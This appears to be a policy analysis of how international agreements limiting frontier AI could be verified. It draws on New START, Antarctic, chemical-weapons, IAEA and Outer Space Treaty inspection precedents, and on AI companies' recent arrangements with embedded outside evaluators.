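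New START is the closest model for two rival AI powers. It allowed each side ten visits a year to sites with deployed nuclear weapons systems and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) describes it as the first treaty that let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation, put the number of Russian sites at 35, so American inspectors could visit each about once every two years, compared with an average of once every 10 to 17 years for an Antarctic station.

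The two governments stopped the visits in 2020 because of the pandemic. Washington tried to restart them in 2022, but Moscow refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, three American annual reports in a row said the government could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit without inspections. Liang and Kimball add that in January 2025 the State Department thought Russia might have exceeded the limit slightly during parts of 2024, but was highly confident that it had not done so on a large scale. Similarly, a government that lost access to a rival's AI facilities could still see a huge new data centre from space, but not a modest breach inside an existing one.

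New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day, President Donald Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

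American observers inspected Russia's Progress station in Antarctica about two weeks before New START expired, although Russia had admitted no American inspectors to its nuclear bases under that treaty since 2020. Antarctic inspections survived a quarrel that ended nuclear ones between the same two governments, most likely because much less was at stake in Antarctica. AI facilities matter more to both sides than Antarctic stations do, so access to them would probably be as vulnerable to a quarrel about something else as access to nuclear bases was.

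New START also had a maximum term of 15 years, while the Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the original START treaty of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. That treaty had a 15-year term and let either side leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. Rivals would find an AI agreement easier to sign if they could leave it. But a state that left would keep whatever its inspectors had learned, which is another reason to limit what inspectors see.

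The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules go further than New START's. A member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the international team reaches the country, and must provide access within 108 hours of its arrival. With the minimum notice, a host that used all its time would have five days to prepare. The team can monitor the exits and inspect departing vehicles, but it can't inspect people or their private cars. An employee could therefore drive home with a model's weights, although nobody could remove 100,000 chips unnoticed.

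Inside the site, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to pick only a share of the buildings to enter. It must make every reasonable effort to show that the parts they could not see have nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover.

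These rules suit chemical plants, where much of the evidence is in tanks, pipes and soil. In a data centre, inspectors come to check the computers themselves, so a right to log the computers off could defeat the inspection. Random selection would transfer much better, since inspectors could use it to choose which chips' serial numbers to read.

As of July 2025, no government had requested a challenge inspection, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW had instead sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and other countries. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites.

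Governments may avoid the procedure because a request amounts to an accusation, and the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Antarctic observers can visit a station without suspecting anyone. Some members have also neglected the practical arrangements, perhaps partly because the procedure goes unused. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated entry points for inspectors.

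Most IAEA visits are routine, so a visit does not imply that the agency suspects a state of wrongdoing. How often the agency visits a facility depends on the facility's type and how much nuclear material it holds and processes, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The agency can also request a special inspection when it lacks the information it needs. Between visits it relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

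The nuclear bargain is unequal, however. States without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which only states that meet an international agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. This might open facilities in countries that depend on imports, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, which controls much of the chip supply.

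Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities offer no equivalent physical evidence, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Inspectors could still count chips, so nuclear-style inspection suits a limit on hardware better than a limit on what AI models can do.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes closest to the Antarctic rule. It opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to other members "on a basis of reciprocity", so a state that closed its own station could hardly insist on visiting others. Nobody has built a station there, and the right remains untested. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) notes that inspections on the ground seemed problematic at the time because of secret reconnaissance programmes. The superpowers thus opened the Moon, where they had nothing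 to hide, but not their spy satellites, which AI data centres resemble more closely.

### Choices for an AI agreement

Negotiators would first have to decide who inspects. National inspectors could act without a committee's consent, as they do in Antarctica, but the host would suspect visiting AI experts of spying. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from challenge inspection teams, though the accuser may name an observer.

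An international team would seem less threatening but might be hard to staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and few of them would want to become inspectors. Inspectors could count machines without such expertise, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that judging AI capabilities requires an inspector as capable as the developer. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches. An international technical body would coordinate inspections and pass all its information to the United States and China, which would also use their own intelligence services to check compliance.

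With unlimited access to AI facilities, inspectors would not have to negotiate entry to each room, and a cheating state would have fewer places to hide violations. Rival states are unlikely to accept this, however, because they could not risk having their models stolen. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden training run, but not enough to see exactly what tasks the chips perform. Most of the instruments this would require still need development. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to allow each other more access or accept less information about each other's facilities.

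A much more limited option is to keep inspectors outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stationed at the gates of former missile factories weighed and sometimes X-rayed large departing vehicles without entering the site. Inspectors at a data centre's gate could watch for chips leaving in bulk, and instruments might record the power supply, but the inspectors would learn very little about the work inside.

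An agreement can combine surprise visits with an annual quota, as New START did. The quota protects the host from constant disruption, and short notice limits its chance to prepare. But if a rival used its last visit of the year in October, the host would know that no inspector could come before January, so it makes sense for the rival to save at least one visit until late December.

The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. While the inspectors wait, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder to smuggle out a model's weights. But each inspection needs a consensus of the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters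 of the executive council's members vote to stop it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could at least define a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

Inspecting only the largest sites would cost less and leave universities and small companies alone. These sites are also the easiest to find.

The case for including smaller sites grows stronger over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an agreement that began with sites of 10,000 chips would have to include sites of about 1,100 after two years, and about 120 after four, to keep covering models of the same ability. Several smaller sites might also train a model together. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could take part, so a minimum of 10,000 might miss such a project from the start.

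Military sites are the greatest difficulty for a promise of peaceful use. Armed forces would not want foreign inspectors near computers that process intelligence or plan operations, and a government might sign only if the agreement exempted military sites. It could then move forbidden work to an exempt site. Scher and colleagues propose more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites, but admit that this different treatment might weaken the agreement if parties saw it as unfair.

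New START shows that rivals can sometimes accept inspectors at working nuclear bases. The inspectors checked declared weapons and did not have to judge whether their use was peaceful. A similar check that counts chips at the largest AI sites, including military ones, is probably the most that two rivals would accept at first.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

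OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements suggest that a developer can admit outsiders without giving up control of all its secrets. The right to redact works much like managed access. Evaluators who stay for months can also follow up on an answer they doubt, which an observer visiting for one afternoon cannot do. But the companies agreed to all this voluntarily, and no treaty obliges them to continue. The evaluators assess safety rather than verifying for a rival government that nobody is using the models for military purposes.

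For this arrangement to become a check between states, the United States and China would each have to accept the other's officials inside its companies. Scher and colleagues propose embedding auditors from both countries in selected high-risk organisations. They cite the two resident inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator places at each commercial power plant as a precedent for constant oversight, but those inspectors work for the host country's own government.

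Governments have so far promised much less. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The pledge concerns safety and gives no state the right to enter another's AI facilities. Neither the United States nor China signed it.
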